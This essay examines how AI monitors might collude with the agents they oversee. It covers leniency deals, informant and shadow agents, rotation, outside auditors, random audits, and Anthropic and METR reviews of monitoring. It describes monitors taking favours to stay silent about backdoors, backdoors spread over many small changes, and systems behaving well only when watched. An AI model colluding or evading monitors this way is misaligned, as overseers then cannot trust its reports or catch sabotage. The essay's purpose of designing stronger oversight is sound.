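Leniency works only if the members of a plot suspect each other. Suppose two monitors each gain 20 from a secret arrangement and lose 50 if it comes out. If the staff have a 10 percent chance of discovering it on their own, staying silent is worth 15 on average, so neither monitor will confess for a pardon that only spares it punishment. But if one thinks there is more than a one in three chance that the other will confess, it does better to confess first. A pardon, like a reward, does little against copies that always make the same choice.

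The threat of punishment must also follow the system that deserves it. A company is still the same company a year after it pays a fine, but developers can reset an AI system, copy it or release a slightly altered version, and Idowu and colleagues warn that its record may then disappear. A monitor that forgets everything at the end of a task may not be deterred by penalties on its successors. The staff could keep the record and apply it to all versions of the model, but they would then be punishing some versions for what others did.

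AI systems that have done nothing wrong, and so have nothing to confess, can still earn rewards for whistleblowing. Idowu and colleagues cite research suggesting that American schemes that pay informants a share of the fines bring in many more good tips. They describe several kinds of AI informant. A peer does ordinary work alongside the other agents and earns a bounty if an overseer confirms its report. A shadow agent only watches and is rewarded only for detecting collusion. An adversarial agent disturbs the environment to see whether suspicious coordination continues.

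The shadow agent is the most attractive to the staff because it gains nothing from the coding agent's work. However, a system that earns its reward only from accusations will tend to make too many. If one change in ten thousand contains a backdoor, and the monitor catches 90 percent of these but also flags 1 percent of harmless changes, fewer than 1 percent of its reports will be correct. Staff who have to read a hundred false alarms for each real one may themselves become careless. Idowu and colleagues also expect an accusation to be hard to verify when an AI system supports it with a probability or a summary instead of documents.

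An AI system that reports on its peers risks retaliation, because other agents may learn to recognise it as an informant and exclude it from profitable work. European law requires safe reporting channels to protect employees from the same risk. For AI systems, this is one of the easier problems to solve, because staff can receive a report privately, reproduce the fault with another tool, and act on it without revealing which monitor made the report.

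### Rotation and independence

Regulators who deal with one industry for years can come to see things as the industry does, even if nobody bribes them. Idowu and colleagues call this cognitive capture and note that many agencies rotate staff to prevent it. Rotation also limits bribes that an agent gives in instalments. If the coding agent can do the monitor favours worth 5 a week, the monitor gains 60 by staying silent for twelve weeks, but only 20 if staff replace it after four. Rotation would not reduce the value of an immediate bribe, such as access to the servers.

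Staff can replace an AI monitor with a fresh copy every morning, whereas human auditors need months to learn a new client's business. This should reduce the leniency that AI critics showed towards systems they had a good record with, since the new copy has no such record. But it would have the same goals and blind spots as the copy it replaced. To change those, the staff would have to rotate between different models, as Idowu and colleagues suggest. They would also need to keep their own log of what each monitor saw, because a coding agent could spread a backdoor over weeks of small changes that each look harmless to a new monitor.

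Independence matters most when the monitor's goals are in doubt. In some construction projects, an outside "probity adviser" attends the meetings where officials compare bids, solely to watch how they behave. An AI monitor from another company might watch AI systems in the same way. But it may not be independent if both companies trained their systems on similar data, or if the second company has rebranded the same underlying model.

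Idowu and colleagues also recommend audits at unpredictable times, so that systems cannot behave well only when they expect scrutiny. These audits are more likely to catch plots that require many false approvals. If people thoroughly recheck 1 percent of the monitor's approvals, they have a 1 percent chance of catching a plot that needs a single false approval, but about a 39 percent chance if it needs fifty.

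### How far developers rely on AI monitors

Developers already depend on AI to review what other AI systems have done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A first scan of about 481 million transcripts looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. A person reading one of these a minute would need about 77 years of full-time work. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

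An earlier search by AI agents covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that should have been included. Anthropic discovered the omission in August 2026 while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and one of the four incidents was in that set. Nothing suggests that the agents were disloyal. The episode supports the case for outside auditors, because preparing for one led the company to find the gap before the auditor had read anything.

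A search by Claude for misconduct by Claude also has the weakness that Mohseni models, since the reviewer and the system under review come from one developer and may share goals. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic considers it "likely" that its safeguards would mitigate catastrophic harm if the misalignment were already known or appeared only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" if it were unknown and pervasive. Anthropic thinks severe misalignment of this second kind is very unlikely to exist. Pervasive misalignment is the kind that monitors would be most likely to share.

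METR staff examined these claims in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. They gave less credit to the safeguards or to alignment training. They judged Anthropic's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

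If they are right, people are safe for now largely because the AI systems could not do well by breaking with humans. That protection will weaken as the systems become more capable, whether or not the monitors become more trustworthy.

The review had limits as an audit. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. It removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions, so the veto does not seem to have softened the criticism. But readers cannot know whether a company with a veto has suppressed a harsher review by someone else.

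Anthropic has since changed these terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would have access similar to an employee's and would publish its findings. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto the team's reports. It also states that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess. These terms resemble the best human practice more closely, although Anthropic still decides whom to invite. Other developers have also accepted some outside scrutiny. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside AI companies.

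Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish figures on how well they oversee their AI agents and can intervene in what the agents do. These figures could show how much of the agents' work goes unmonitored, but code would count as fully covered even if an AI monitor read every line and did not report a backdoor it had found.

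Much current monitoring relies on what a model writes, including its reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says his team at Anthropic worries that such monitoring will catch less as models reason more without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team is therefore developing monitors that inspect a model's internal activity, partly by translating it into text. Anthropic already uses some of these monitors on models in operation, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

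Tools of this kind could eventually help the staff find out why their monitor didn't report the hidden entrance. If the monitor's internal activity showed that it had recognised the entrance, the staff could rule out a blind spot. Signs that it was weighing the coding agent's offer would point to disloyalty. The staff would first have to test the tool on monitors whose reasons they already knew, because a mistranslation could make an honest mistake look like disloyalty.
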